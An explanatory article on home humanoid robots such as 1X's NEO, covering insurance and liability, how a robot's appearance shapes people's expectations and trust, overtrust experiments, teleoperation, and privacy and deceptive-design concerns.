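Emily Kate Genatowski, a historian and doctoral candidate at the University of Vienna, has tried to insure a humanoid robot at home. In her TED talk, *My Year Living with a Robot*, she describes spending most of a year with a Unitree G1, which she calls Tova. The robot could detect obstacles, but it also gestured, and it broke cups, vases and all her wine glasses. When she asked her insurer to add it to her policy, the company thought she was joking and had never heard of insurance for home robots, according to *Convivir durante un año con un robot humanoide implica algunas «cuestiones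 prácticas»* (Alvy, 2026).

One owner's experience with one insurer does not show that cover is unavailable everywhere. But setting a premium is difficult, because the insurer needs to know how often robots cause damage and how much each claim costs. If a single robot ran for 8 hours a day for a year and injured nobody, that would only show that its injury rate was below about one per 1,000 hours. An insurer could estimate how often robots break glasses from a modest number of homes, but serious injuries are too rare for that.

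EU product-liability law lets an injured person claim compensation from the maker of a defective product. Genatowski therefore goes too far in The Recursive's *Who Pays When the Robot Breaks a Window?* by saying that responsibility now falls solely on the owner, who did not program the robot. But proving a defect can be hard when the cause is a learned model that the maker has since updated.

Her company, PSL GmbH, has developed a system that uses sensor readings and maintenance logs to divide blame among the owner, manufacturer, software developer and network provider, so she has a commercial interest in the problem. The system would need records detailed enough to show which version of the model was running and whether its force cap was on. In *Presenting… Emily Genatowski* (2026), published in the University of Vienna's magazine Rudolphina, she also proposes digital identities for humanoids,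 which could link each robot to its safety certificates, maintenance logs and insurance.

Agility argues that international standards would help insurers by letting them check whether a new robot complies. That check could remain valid for years if it covers a physical limit of the robot's body, but for a trained model the insurer would also need to know which version was certified and how many hours that version had run.

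## How a robot's appearance shapes expectations and trust

Families will decide how close to let a baby crawl to a robot by looking at it and watching it work for a while. Few will ask which version of the robot's model an assessor certified. The many experiments on how people judge robots measure four different things, and a finding about one may not hold for another.

Suppose a man visits his daughter and finds a new robot folding laundry in her living room. He guesses that it can lift a basket but not climb the stairs, which is a judgement of its expected ability. How relaxed or nervous he feels when it rolls past his chair is perceived safety. If he tells his daughter that he trusts the robot, that is stated trust. When the doorbell rings, he can carry his grandson to the door or leave him on the rug beside the robot. Leaving him there is reliance, and it is the only one of these responses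 that could get the boy hurt.

Overtrust means relying on a robot more than its abilities or reliability warrant. To detect it, a researcher has to know both what people did and how reliable the robot was, so a questionnaire is not enough. In a widely used measure of perceived safety, part of the Godspeed questionnaires that Bartneck and colleagues published in 2009, people rate how anxious or relaxed, and how agitated or calm, they feel. It doesn't measure how likely the robot is to injure anyone, so a slow, quiet robot with a dangerously strong arm could score well. Stated trust has a similar weakness. Hancock, Billings and colleagues warn in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2011) that people who say they will trust a robot do not always act that way.

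### Guessing a robot's abilities from its shape

People tend to infer what a robot can do from how it looks. Haring, Watanabe and colleagues (2018) named this tendency the form-function attribution bias in *FFAB*. According to *Elements of Robot Morphology* (2026), they found that users often overestimate a robot's capabilities because of its form. Axelsson et al. (2022) describe the bias as a cognitive shortcut in *Robots as Mental Well-being Coaches*.

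Judging a robot's abilities by its appearance often works. Someone who sees that a robot vacuum has no arm can safely conclude that it won't take a pan off the hob. This approach works badly for abilities that come from software. In research by Axelsson et al., participants expected Pepper, a humanoid with a head and arms, to hold a conversation, but did not expect a robot dog to speak. Yet a maker can now put the same language model in either. Five fingers are also weak evidence that a robot can pour tea, because the difficult part is controlling them.

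Rodney Brooks, who co-founded iRobot, offers a rule for designers in *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Robotics*. He writes that a robot's appearance "makes a promise about what it can do and how smart it is", and that people will not accept a robot that falls short. His examples are iRobot products. The Roomba's flat disc shape correctly suggests that it can clean floors but cannot climb a step, and its handle suggests that a person can pick it up. The PackBot, a military robot, has tracks like a miniature tank's, which suggest that it can cross rough ground, and PackBots did drive up rubble-covered staircases after the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011.

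Brooks bases the rule on almost five decades of building robots, not on experiments, and he is mainly concerned with disappointed customers. He therefore allows a robot to do slightly more than its looks suggest. That is good for sales but can be unsafe. If a robot can reach 20 cm further than it appears to, a parent may leave scissors within its reach.

### What people expected of 165 robots

*Using Design Metaphors to Understand User Expectations of Socially Interactive Robot Embodiments* (Dennler, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) provides the broadest evidence on what people expect robots to be able to do. The researchers collected pictures of 165 robots designed to interact with people and showed the pictures to paid participants on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. They edited out anything the robots were holding and showed each robot from the front and the side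 on a white background, next to the outline of a person or a hand for scale.

In the first study, 382 participants named the people, animals, characters or objects that each robot resembled. They came up with 199 comparisons, including a toddler, a cat and a vacuum cleaner. In the second, 803 people rated the robots' social qualities, such as warmth and competence. In the third, 805 people rated what the robots seemed able to do and suggested jobs for them.

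The table groups the robots by what they most resembled. Scores run from −3 to 3, and zero is neutral.

| Expectation | Human-like (46 robots) | Machine-like (91 robots) | Animal-like (28 robots) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Ability to perceive and interpret | 0.95 | 0.26 | −0.14 |
| Warmth | −0.58 | −0.83 | −0.65 |
| Discomfort | −0.31 | −0.57 | −0.73 |

People also expected human-like robots to be the best at moving around and handling objects, and animal-like robots to be the worst. They thought animal-like robots made good companions, and assigned household chores to the other two groups.

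These averages are precise because the team collected more than 3,000 usable ratings in each of the last two studies, but the differences between robot types are small. The type of robot explained about 5% of the variation in ratings of perception and less than 2% in the other three rows. Two people's ratings of the same robot could easily differ by more than the average gap between a robot dog and a humanoid.

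Apparent age made a bigger difference. Robots that reminded people of a baby scored 0.08 for competence, compared with 0.78 for a toddler and 0.96 for an adult. A childlike body may therefore lead people to expect less of a home robot, although these were different robots rather than one robot in three sizes. Among robots that people compared to a toy, those that looked more literally like toys also seemed less perceptive.

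Height mattered for more of the ratings than any other feature. Taller robots seemed more competent and better able to handle objects, but they also caused more discomfort and were less likeable. A short robot may put people at ease partly because they expect less of it. However, the search for important features was exploratory and set a low bar for including one. The robots' heights also clustered around 25 cm and 150 cm, so the comparison is mostly between tabletop gadgets and person-sized machines. It provides little evidence about whether a 168 cm humanoid would seem more dangerous than a 150 cm one.

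Robots that looked better at moving and handling things also seemed better at perceiving and at expressing themselves (correlations above 0.63), although in a real robot these abilities depend on separate parts and software. How much people liked a robot was not strongly related to what they thought it could do. It was much more closely related to how uncomfortable the robot made them (a correlation of −0.74), so people may like a robot's design without having thought about how strong its arm is.

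The participants in these studies all lived in the United States and saw only still pictures of robots. Dennler and colleagues therefore treat the results as starting expectations that experience may change. This makes the results most relevant to visitors, who have no experience with the robot.

### Human-like design and the feeling of safety

Designers often make robots human-like, hoping people will find them easier to deal with. Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch (2021) tested this in *A Meta-Analysis on the Effectiveness of Anthropomorphism in Human-Robot Interaction*. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into an average effect. This one combined 187 effects from 78 studies with about 6,000 participants, and covered human-like behaviour and communication as well as looks.

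Overall, human-like design had a medium positive effect on how people responded to robots. By convention, a medium effect is about half a standard deviation, which would mean that the average person who met the more human-like robot responded more positively than roughly 69% of those who met the other one. But Roesler and colleagues found no positive effect on perceived safety, empathy or how well people performed a task with the robot, which are some of the outcomes that matter most in a home. Human-like design helped consistently when the robot's job was social, and less consistently in other kinds of work.

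A maker can't assume that adding a face and two arms will make people feel safer. But the lack of a positive effect doesn't show that a human shape frightens people. Most of the studies measured how people perceived the robot's character, and fewer measured each of the other outcomes, so they could have missed a modest effect on perceived safety.

*The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) reviews evidence that people attribute more mental abilities to robots that look more human, though the relationship may not be linear. This could matter for semantic safety, because a babysitter who believes that a robot understands children may assume it knows not to give a baby a whole blueberry. The babysitter would not expect a trolley with an arm to know this.

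A human-like appearance can make a robot seem more competent even when it performs poorly. Dennler and colleagues cite an experiment in which a human-like robot and a smart speaker both failed while giving cooking instructions. People still considered the robot more competent than the speaker.

A robot's job can affect trust as much as its looks. Biermann, Brauner and Ziefle (2020), in *How context and design shape human-robot trust and attributions*, surveyed 228 people in Germany, aged 15 to 80. Each participant read about a robot working either in a factory or in care, and saw pictures of a human-like and a functional version. People trusted the functional factory robot more than the human-like factory robot or either care robot.

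People also judged the functional care robot to be much stronger than the human-like one, with average ratings of 1.31 and 2.46 on a scale from 0 (strong) to 5 (weak). They found the human-like robot much more warm-hearted. The gap in strength was far smaller for the factory robots, at 1.32 and 1.63. The team kept the descriptions and the style of the pictures as similar as possible, so people seem to have judged strength largely from the robot's design. But a drawing doesn't show how powerful a robot's motors are, and a robot that lifts patients needs a lot of power even if its face looks gentle.

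Huang and Moore similarly found that a talking robot's face and voice affected how warm it seemed at first, while its intended use had more influence on how competent it seemed.

A robot's clothing and materials may also affect trust. Biermann and colleagues cite research by Stuck and Rogers in which older adults treated them as signs of whether they could trust a care robot, presumably because care involves so much touching. A soft fabric cover could therefore raise trust whether or not there is padding underneath. Padding would justify some of that trust because it reduces the force of a slow blow, but it would not justify trusting the robot to choose the right tablets.

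In another study that Biermann and colleagues cite, participants preferred a human to give them medication or feed them with a spoon, but preferred a robot for some other tasks, such as putting someone to bed or helping them use the toilet. This suggests that people do not choose tasks for care robots by the risk of physical injury, because lifting a person into bed takes far more force than handing over a pill, and a mistake could end in a fall. Participants may have been thinking about embarrassment, or about which mistakes they would notice.

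### Appearance compared with performance

Meta-analyses by Hancock and colleagues suggest that a robot's performance influences trust more than its looks do. Their 2011 analysis drew on studies published between 1996 and 2010. It separated a robot's performance, such as its reliability and rate of false alarms, from its attributes, such as its personality, how human-like it is and how close it comes to people.

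| Analysis | Link between performance and trust | Link between attributes and trust |
|---|---|---|
| 2011, correlations | r = 0.34 (5 studies) | r = 0.03 (5 studies) |
| 2011, experiments | d = 0.71 (2 studies) | d = 0.47 (8 studies) |
| 2021 update, correlations | r = 0.60 | r = 0.45 |

The square of a correlation, r, is the share of the variation in trust associated with the other factor. In 2011 that was about 12% for performance and almost nothing for attributes. The difference between two groups in standard deviations is d. At a d of 0.47, the average person in one group scores higher than about 68% of the other group, and at 0.71, higher than about 76%.

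The experiments in the first analysis therefore show that attributes can have an effect, even though the correlational studies found hardly any. One possible reason is that experimenters deliberately compare very different robots, while the robots in a correlational study may differ little. The larger effect of performance in that row comes from only two experiments, so it is uncertain whether performance has more effect than attributes.

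The researchers later updated the analysis in *Evolving Trust in Robots*. The table's figures for the update come from *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), which describes it as covering 142 studies and 7,458 people. Performance is still more strongly associated with trust than attributes are, and the margins of error do not overlap (0.54 to 0.65 for performance, 0.37 to 0.52 for attributes). But attributes now account for about 20% of the variation in trust, up from almost nothing in the 2011 correlations, while performance accounts for 36%.

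None of these figures measures the effect of appearance alone. The later category of attributes also includes transparency and predictability, which depend mainly on how a robot behaves. The first analysis relied almost entirely on self-reported trust, usually measured once, after a single interaction.

Before a robot has done anything, a family can judge it by little more than its looks and its maker's reputation. Later they can also judge its performance, but what they see is mostly routine, so they can still trust the robot too much when the harm is rare. If a robot does 1,000 chores without hurting anyone, a family will probably feel confident, but by the 3/n rule that record only shows that it causes fewer than about three injuries per 1,000 chores.

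*Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* reports that, in the updated analysis, a bad experience lowered trust more than an equally good one raised it. Hancock and colleagues give the example of SWORD, a combat robot the US deployed to Iraq in 2007. It was fully operational, but soldiers never used it in the field because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly and they did not trust it to be safe. If a home robot startles its owner in the first week, the owner may likewise stop using it, even if the movement was harmless.

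### Cute faces and eerie ones

A robot's face is easy to change without changing what the robot can do. Earlier research had found that people trust adults with babyish faces more, so *The Influence of Facial Features on the Perceived Trustworthiness of a Social Robot* (Barrow and Moore, 2025) tested whether the same was true of a robot. The study used a Furhat, a robot head that projects an animated face onto a mask from behind, and gave it eight faces by combining large or small eyes, round or narrow eyes, and thick or thin eyebrows.

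Thirty-two people at the University of Sheffield sat opposite the robot and rated every face. They also played the Trust Game, in which a player decides how many tokens to give a partner, the tokens multiply, and the partner decides how many to give back. A player who gives more risks more on the partner's goodwill. The researchers did not reveal what the robot gave back, so players had little except the face to judge it by.

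Round eyes raised trust on both measures. On a seven-point scale, the four faces with round eyes averaged 4.31 and the four with narrow eyes 3.75. Large eyes made no overall difference, and some participants called them "very intense" or "alien in appearance". The most trusted face had small, round eyes and thin eyebrows. Exaggerating a baby's features therefore does not always make a face cuter, at least on this robot, whose mask made some of the faces look unnatural.

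All eight faces belonged to the same robot, so none deserved more trust than another. The stakes were low, since participants were playing for a chance to win one of two £25 vouchers. They were 25 years old on average and saw the faces one after another, which may have made small differences stand out. A family sees the same face every day and may stop noticing its eyes while still noticing mistakes such as broken cups.

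Participants' dislike of the large eyes resembles the uncanny valley, which the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in 1970. Mori suggested that people like robots more as the robots become more human-like, until they are almost human and suddenly seem eerie. If eeriness also lowered trust, it might keep people from relying too much on very human-like robots.

*Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025) reviewed 53 studies of whether eeriness affects trust in robots, animated characters, chatbots and voices. Many found that eeriness reduced trust, while others found no significant effect. The result seemed to depend on the kind of agent, on whether its looks, voice and behaviour matched, and on how people interacted with it.

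The review cannot show how often human-like robots seem eerie, because it included comparisons between robots only if they had found the expected pattern of liking or disliking. It is more informative about research methods. In 42 of the 53 studies, participants only looked at pictures, videos or transcripts. Only seven used a physical robot that was present or responding in real time. Twenty-two recruited through universities or schools, and 14 had fewer than 50 participants. Most measured trust by asking participants about it.

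These choices make the results a poor guide to reliance at home. A student looking at a photograph risks nothing by trusting the robot, and can't feel how hard it pushes or hear its motors. An older person who needs help getting out of a chair may rely on a robot even if it seems eerie, because nobody else is there to help. Alipour and colleagues describe one experiment, by Kulms and Kopp, that measured what people did as well as what they said. Participants reported more trust when an agent looked more human, but whether they followed its advice depended on how good the advice was.

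### Following a robot during a fire alarm

That result suggests that people are sensible when it counts, but a well-known experiment with a physical robot suggests otherwise. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a wheeled robot led each of 26 people to a meeting room. The robot had lit-up arms for pointing and a sign identifying it as an emergency guide. It guided half of the people well, but with the other half it went into the wrong room and circled there before finding the right one.

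While each participant was in the meeting room with the door closed, the team filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. When the participant came out, the robot was pointing towards an unfamiliar exit, although they could still leave the way they had come in. All 26 participants followed the robot, including those who had just seen it get lost.

People followed the robot in all 26 trials, but the true rate of following in that situation could still be as low as about 89%. Follow-up tests with smaller groups made the robot's failures more obvious. Even when the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most people did not leave by the safe route they already knew.

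The team had expected a different result. In their earlier experiments with emergencies simulated on a computer screen, people whom a robot had guided badly were less willing to follow it afterwards. Online studies should therefore be used cautiously to predict reliance, although the experiments differed in more than the smoke. People in a smoky corridor have little time to think, and the participants may also have assumed that the researchers, who had introduced the robot, would not let it lead them into danger.

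The experiment shows that people may rely on a robot under pressure even after being told or seeing that it is unreliable, which matters for any home robot that offers to help in a fire. It does not show how much the robot's appearance contributed, because everyone met the same machine. The robot's sign may have mattered more than its shape. A plain robot without a sign, or a person pointing the same way, would have been a useful comparison.

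### Odd requests from a faulty home robot

Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) ran a calmer experiment in a setting closer to a real home. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, 40 people met a wheeled companion robot in a house that the University of Hertfordshire uses for research. The robot behaved correctly with half the visitors, but with the others it made obvious mistakes, such as moving in the wrong direction.

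The robot then asked the visitors to throw away unopened letters, pour orange juice on a plant and use someone else's password to get into a laptop. Visitors who had met the faulty robot rated it as less reliable and less trustworthy, but they were about as likely as other visitors to do what it asked. Most visitors threw away the letters, and around two-thirds poured the juice. Their willingness depended more on the kind of request than on the robot's mistakes, and partly on whether they could undo the result.

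Stated trust fell, but compliance hardly changed. This is consistent with the meta-analyses by Hancock and colleagues, which found a strong link between performance and trust but relied mainly on what people said. With only 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in behaviour. The visitors also knew they were taking part in research, and a guest may go along with a strange request out of politeness or because it could do little harm. Nobody has shown that they would have done the same at home after a month with the robot.

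People's willingness to do what a robot asks weakens the argument that a small or weak body makes it safe. A robot too short to reach the medicine cabinet can ask a visitor to fetch the tablets. A short or weak robot that can talk will therefore avoid causing this kind of harm only if its model does not make dangerous requests or people refuse them.

### Letting a robot through a locked door

*Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017) tested a similar weakness outside the laboratory and varied the robot's appearance. The researchers placed a small, remotely controlled wheeled robot outside a locked student dormitory at Harvard University, where it asked passersby to let it in. The robot was plain in one version of the test, while in another it carried food and posed as a delivery robot from a made-up company called Robot Grub.

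| Situation | Who let the robot through | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain robot asks one person to let it out | 4 of 10 people | 40% |
| Plain robot asks one person to let it in | 3 of 16 people | 19% |
| Plain robot asks a group to let it in | 10 of 14 groups | 71% |
| Delivery robot asks one person to let it in | 16 of 21 people | 76% |

The samples are small, but the disguise made a large difference. Based on 3 of 16 people, the true rate for the plain robot could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 46%. The range for the delivery robot is 53% to 92%, so the two ranges do not overlap. The body, motors and remote operator were the same in both cases, but the disguise gave people a familiar reason for the robot to be there.

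Groups were also much more willing than individuals to let the plain robot in. People in a group may feel safer, or each may assume that someone else would object if there were a problem. Either could happen at a family party, where a dozen guests share a room with a robot and nobody in particular is watching it.

All the tests took place at one university, where residents are probably used to odd projects and to holding doors for strangers. Delivery robots were also a novelty in 2017. Now that they are more familiar, such a disguise could be more convincing, or people could be quicker to notice the wrong logo.

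Eight residents told the researchers they had thought the robot might be carrying a bomb, and seven of them opened the door anyway. If the researchers had only asked in a questionnaire whether residents had worried about the robot, they would have classed those seven as cautious.

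## When a robot looks more limited than it is

The Harvard residents misjudged why a robot was at their door, and people at home can also misjudge what a robot can do, even if nobody has disguised it. 1X's NEO has a knitted suit over a padded body, and Fortune (2026) describes it as soft and slow-moving. But 1X lists a top running speed of 6.2 metres per second and a lift of 154 lb (70 kg), more than twice the robot's own weight.

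### NEO's listed and demonstrated abilities

Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried NEO around its launch in October 2025. The robot nearly toppled over while closing a dishwasher and took two minutes to fold a shirt, according to an extract in Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid ‘Robot’ Housekeeper* (2025). A person wearing a virtual-reality headset was controlling it. Anyone watching could have overestimated NEO's AI model and underestimated its motors.

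1X has since published trials of NEO working by itself with a new model (1X, 2026). The robot attempted eight tasks 30 times each, including ironing a shirt and opening a sliding door. 1X reports steady success on several tasks but difficulty with pouring and drawing.

| Ability | What 1X lists | What the public evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting | 70 kg | No test conditions on the specification page |
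| Carrying | 25 kg | No test conditions on the specification page |
| Running | 6.2 m/s (22 km/h) | Little independent evidence |
| Remote control | From anywhere, by app and VR headset | An operator did every chore in Stern's test |
| Working alone | Basic autonomy at first, more over time | Mixed results on eight tasks in January 2026 |

In a personal blog post, *1X NEO Review (2026)*, Mchunu (2026) notes that independent verification of sustained running at that speed remains limited. A buyer therefore has reason to doubt the ability, but a safety assessor should not assume that the robot lacks it when its maker lists it.

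A 30 kg robot moving at 6.2 m/s has about 577 joules of kinetic energy, more than twice the energy of NEO falling over. At its listed walking speed of 1.4 m/s, it has about 29 joules. A family that has only seen the robot walk has seen it move with about a twentieth of the energy it has at 6.2 m/s.

NEO's low weight limits how hard it can push sideways, because its feet slip. If the friction coefficient between its feet and the floor is 0.5, it can push steadily with about 150 newtons (0.5 × 30 kg × 9.8 m/s²). But it could push harder with a foot braced against a wall, and its weight does not limit how hard it can squeeze something between its arms. Lifting 70 kg takes about 690 N, more than ten times the pain limit for the face. 1X doesn't state the posture for that lift, and NEO's hands may not be able to press that hard in other directions.

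### Which of NEO's limits are in its body

1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, has said NEO can't pick up very heavy, hot or sharp things, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. That could mean its hands would fail, that code blocks the attempt, or that the model hasn't learned how. A software update could remove the last two limits.

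In January 2026, 1X showed NEO ironing a shirt. In July, 1X's *NEO's Hands* (2026) listed pouring tea from a kettle and using a screwdriver as things the robot's new hands can do. 1X does not say whether the iron or the kettle was hot. But a hand that can hold a cold kettle by its handle can probably hold a hot one the same way, so Børnich's remark is poor evidence of a limit in NEO's body.

The table sorts NEO's main limits as far as the published facts allow.

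| Limit | Kind | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Steady sideways push of roughly 150 N | Body limit | The grip of its feet, and whether it can brace itself |
| Fingertip force of up to 45 N | Body limit or enforced software limit | Whether the motors or their controllers set the maximum |
| Walking instead of running indoors | Enforced software limit or trained behaviour | Whether any code caps its speed near people |
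| Staying out of "no-go" zones | Enforced software limit | Whether the zones also bind an intruder |
| Avoiding hot, heavy or sharp things | Unclear | Whether 1X still applies this restriction |
| Choosing the safer of two actions | Trained behaviour | How often it chooses wrongly |

The last row is based on a Particle News summary, which says that 1X combines compliant, low-energy hardware with AI designed to reason about risks. The combination is sensible, but 1X would have to specify which limits would remain after a software update before anyone could count them as properties of the robot's body.

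### Strength and sensors under the suit

NEO's finger motors sit in its forearms and pull on tendons that run through the wrists, so its hands can be light and slim without being weak. Its fingertips can exert 45 N, almost four times the cap on Sprout's. The wrist produces 17.75 newton-metres of torque, enough to press with about 180 N at a point 10 cm from the joint if the rest of the arm can support it. That would exceed the pain limit of 140 N for lasting contact with a person's hand.

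The new hands also have a safety advantage. Their gear ratios are between about 5:1 and 15:1, so gearing multiplies the motor's inertia by about 25 to 225, compared with 10,000 at a ratio of 100:1. 1X's videos show the fingers yielding when someone slaps them or closes a drawer on them. This should help protect a child who runs into an idle hand, but it provides less protection if the robot deliberately closes its hand, because the motors then supply the force.

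NEO's sensors and connectivity are also easy to underestimate. 1X lists two fisheye cameras, four microphones that can focus on sound from a particular direction, and a 5G connection for the robot. A fisheye lens has a very wide view, so NEO may be able to film someone it doesn't appear to be facing. If an owner switches off the home Wi-Fi for privacy, the robot may stay online over 5G.

### Abilities added after purchase

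A family may judge a robot correctly when it arrives and be wrong a year later. At NEO's launch, 1X said that its abilities would grow with every software update, as Oitzman reported. The model that 1X tested in January shows how much one update could change:

1. The owner asks for something in words, and the robot takes a picture of the scene.
2. The model generates a video of NEO carrying out the request.
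3. A second model works out which movements would produce that video.
4. NEO makes those movements.

The first model gets much of its ability from internet video, so NEO can attempt tasks that nobody trained it to do. 1X (2026) says in its press release that users can turn "any prompt" into an autonomous action, and gives ironing and brushing a person's hair as examples. Even if NEO has only folded towels before, a user can ask it to brush someone's hair, which would bring its hand close to their eyes.

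A robot that can attempt a task may not do it reliably. When 1X asked NEO to pull a tissue from a box, it succeeded 30% of the time, or 45% when 1X generated eight videos and used the best. The system also needed about 12 seconds of computing to plan five seconds of movement. A toddler could cross the room in that time, so the plan might be based on an outdated view of the room. 1X says faster computing would improve reaction time. These figures are from January, so newer versions may be better.

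Software can also let a robot reach more of a home. 1X's *Artificial Intelligence* describes a movement controller from June 2025 that lets NEO sit, stand and kneel. A humanoid that learns to kneel can reach into the cupboard under the sink, where many families keep bleach, without needing longer arms.

New parts can change a robot even before delivery. 1X opened orders for NEO in October 2025 and revealed its new hands the following July. Humanoid Guide's *NEO Gets New Hands* quotes a statement that the hands in existing videos "are not the hands that will ship". According to Dezeen's *1X Technologies designs humanoid hand to "match or surpass human capability"*, the first NEOs delivered to households will have the new hands. Early customers will therefore get more capable hands than those they saw when they ordered.

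1X says the new hands remove the "hardware ceiling" and "make data the only barrier to capabilities". That may be an exaggeration, but to the extent it is true, it weakens the argument from form factor. If the hands can do almost anything, NEO's training or a software rule keeps it from using a knife, rather than its physical design.

The listed figures have changed too. IoT World Today's *Humanoid Robot Designed to Automate Home Chores* gave an earlier NEO a carrying capacity of 20 kg (44 lb) and a top speed of 12 km/h (7.5 mph). The current listing is 25 kg and 22 km/h. Because the robot's weight is still listed as 66 lb, the higher speed more than triples its maximum kinetic energy. 1X redesigned the hardware between these versions, so this was not simply a software update, but a visitor who remembered the 2024 figures would still underestimate the current robot.

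### A person acting through the robot

NEO's owner can book a 1X employee to supervise or control the robot remotely for a chore it can't do by itself. Owners can also control NEO themselves with the app and a VR headset. In either case, the robot looks much the same as when its own model controls it.

When an operator controls NEO remotely, the robot's physical limits still apply, but its model's training gives little protection because the operator chooses the movements. 1X does not specify whether any force cap also applies to the operator's commands.

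An operator can also make the robot safer, since most adults know not to give a baby a whole blueberry. But operators can feel less than someone in the room. Road to VR compares the job to pouring wine with numb hands, and suggests there may also be a delay. NEO's new fingertips can measure pressure, but that helps an operator only if the controls pass that information on.

The Jerusalem Post reports that 1X lets owners decide when an operator may take over, set no-go zones and blur people in the picture. Børnich acknowledged that security breaches remain a risk. These controls also belong to the owner, not to everyone in the house. A cleaner or a visiting child may not know that a stranger is watching, and a former partner who still has the password might be able to steer the robot without hacking it.

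People also care who the operator is. *Framing Effects on Privacy Concerns about a Home Telepresence Robot* (Rueben, Bernieri and colleagues, 2017) found that privacy judgements changed considerably depending on whether the operator was a stranger or a close confidant. The participants watched animated videos, so the study does not show what they would do at home, but it does suggest that telling people "someone is controlling this robot" leaves out something they care about.

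### What people think a robot can see

Lee, Tang and colleagues (2011) interviewed people about Snackbot, a wheeled robot that delivered snacks in an office. People tended to assume it saw only through the front of its head, as they did, but it also had a camera with an all-round view. The study was preliminary, so it can't show how common this mistake is. But someone who makes the mistake might hold a private letter behind the robot, thinking the robot can't see it.

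People may also be less guarded around a robot than around an ordinary camera. *Older Adults Engage in Privacy Enhancing Behaviors* compared three monitoring conditions, including a camera and a mobile robot. Participants took more precautions around the camera than around the mobile robot, possibly because everyone knows what a camera is for, while a robot seems to have other purposes. The researchers had expected the mobile robot to prompt the most precautions, because its body would remind people that it was monitoring them.

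In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) examined how people judge a household robot that conceals an ability. They gave each of 498 people one of three short stories. In one, a traveller called Alex rents a house with a robot that seems only to clean but also records video, including while Alex is there.

Readers gave the secret recording an average approval score of −74.6 on a scale from −100 to 100. A shop robot that pretended to get sore from lifting scored −39.3, and a care robot that told a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her dead husband would be home soon scored 22.7. Of the 161 people who read about the recording, 117 called it deceptive, and 111 said the property's owner or manager had also been deceptive.

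This result is relevant to any home robot whose job hides some of its abilities, but the robot may not be the main reason people reacted as they did. Many people would object just as strongly to a camera hidden in a smoke alarm. The three stories also differed in setting, motive and potential harm, so the study can't isolate the effect of concealment. And people might react differently to hidden strength than to the hidden camera in the study.

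### Whether a gentle look is deceptive

In *Robot Betrayal*, Danaher says a robot deceives when it sends a signal that breaks the expectations people normally attach to that signal, and doing so serves some further purpose of the robot or of someone else. If a robot consistently behaves as though it cares about someone, he argues, its behaviour is the best evidence available, and calling it fake is usually a mistake. He considers concealing an ability much worse than pretending to have one, and calls concealment a form of betrayal.

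Kaminski and colleagues (2017) imagined a robot that turns its eyes away from someone while a hidden camera keeps recording. Averted eyes normally mean that a person has stopped looking, so the gesture falsely reassures the person being recorded. Leong and Selinger (2019) extend the worry to other human-like features, using the term "dishonest anthropomorphism" for those that mislead people about what a robot is doing. They point out that people respond to such features automatically, which makes it hard to stay on guard. They want robots to signal clearly what they are doing and how they differ from people.

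In *Cuteness as a "Dark Pattern" in Home Robots*, Lacey and Caudwell (2019) argue that a cute robot can create an emotional response that encourages people to reveal personal information. They call this a dark pattern, a design that steers users into choices they might not make if they thought about them, such as a website that hides the button for cancelling a subscription. A family might think more carefully about a microphone on the kitchen table if it weren't inside a robot with big eyes and a small voice.

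Damiano and Dumouchel (2018), whom Danaher discusses, offer a good reply to these criticisms. They argue that human-like cues help people and robots coordinate and need not create false beliefs. If NEO turns its head towards a cup before reaching for it, a person nearby can move out of the way without believing that the robot has feelings. A gentle look may also help a disabled person accept a useful machine that would otherwise frighten them. Padding is also an honest signal in one respect, because it softens a slow blow.

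Whether NEO's suit is deceptive therefore depends on what people conclude from it. A grandmother who sees the suit would be right to expect the robot's arm to feel soft, but wrong to conclude that the robot is too weak to hurt the baby. 1X publishes the 70 kg figure, so it is hard to accuse the company of hiding NEO's strength from buyers. But visitors are unlikely to read a specification page before they sit down next to the robot.

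Danaher advises people who doubt a robot's apparent abilities to look at more of its behaviour. For example, someone who wants to know whether it can see could ask it to describe their clothes. This works badly for strength, because nobody can safely test a robot's grip by offering it an arm. Even months of consistently gentle behaviour would not show how hard it can squeeze.

He also suggests asking whose motives a robot's signals serve. He calls this the Cyrano question, after the play in which Cyrano courts a woman through letters that another man presents as his own. The question fits teleoperation well, because a 1X operator may be helping with the laundry while the session also helps 1X train its robots. Børnich was open about this, telling The Wall Street Journal that without customers' data "we can't make the product better".

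### Remedies and the evidence for them

Makers could start by making sensors visible. A camera could look like a camera, and a mark on the robot could show how far to the side the camera can see. The study of older adults supports this indirectly, since people took more precautions around an ordinary camera. It did not test a robot with clearly marked sensors. *Increasing User Confidence* describes a lack of research on how a social robot's appearance affects privacy, and a lack of warning systems to help people understand what the robots around them can do.

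Published force and speed limits would help if they described the worst case. A useful label would give the robot's greatest squeezing force and speed, state whether hardware or software sets each limit, and name who can raise it. "Hand speed 8 m/s" is less useful than "0.25 m/s near people, capped by software that only the maker can change". An assessor or insurer could check such a claim. No published study appears to have tested whether these labels make families more careful around home robots, and there is reason to doubt it, because people have followed a visibly unreliable robot during a fire alarm.

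NEO's ear rings light up blue when an operator has permission to take over remotely, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*. Research on laptops suggests that many people would miss this light. Portnoff and colleagues (2015) found in *Somebody's Watching Me?* that 45% of participants noticed a webcam's indicator light while working on the computer, and only 5% while doing a paper task in front of the computer. A robot's ears may be easier to see, but not from the next room or for someone with poor eyesight. A spoken announcement that names the operator would reach more people, including visitors who do not know what the blue light means.

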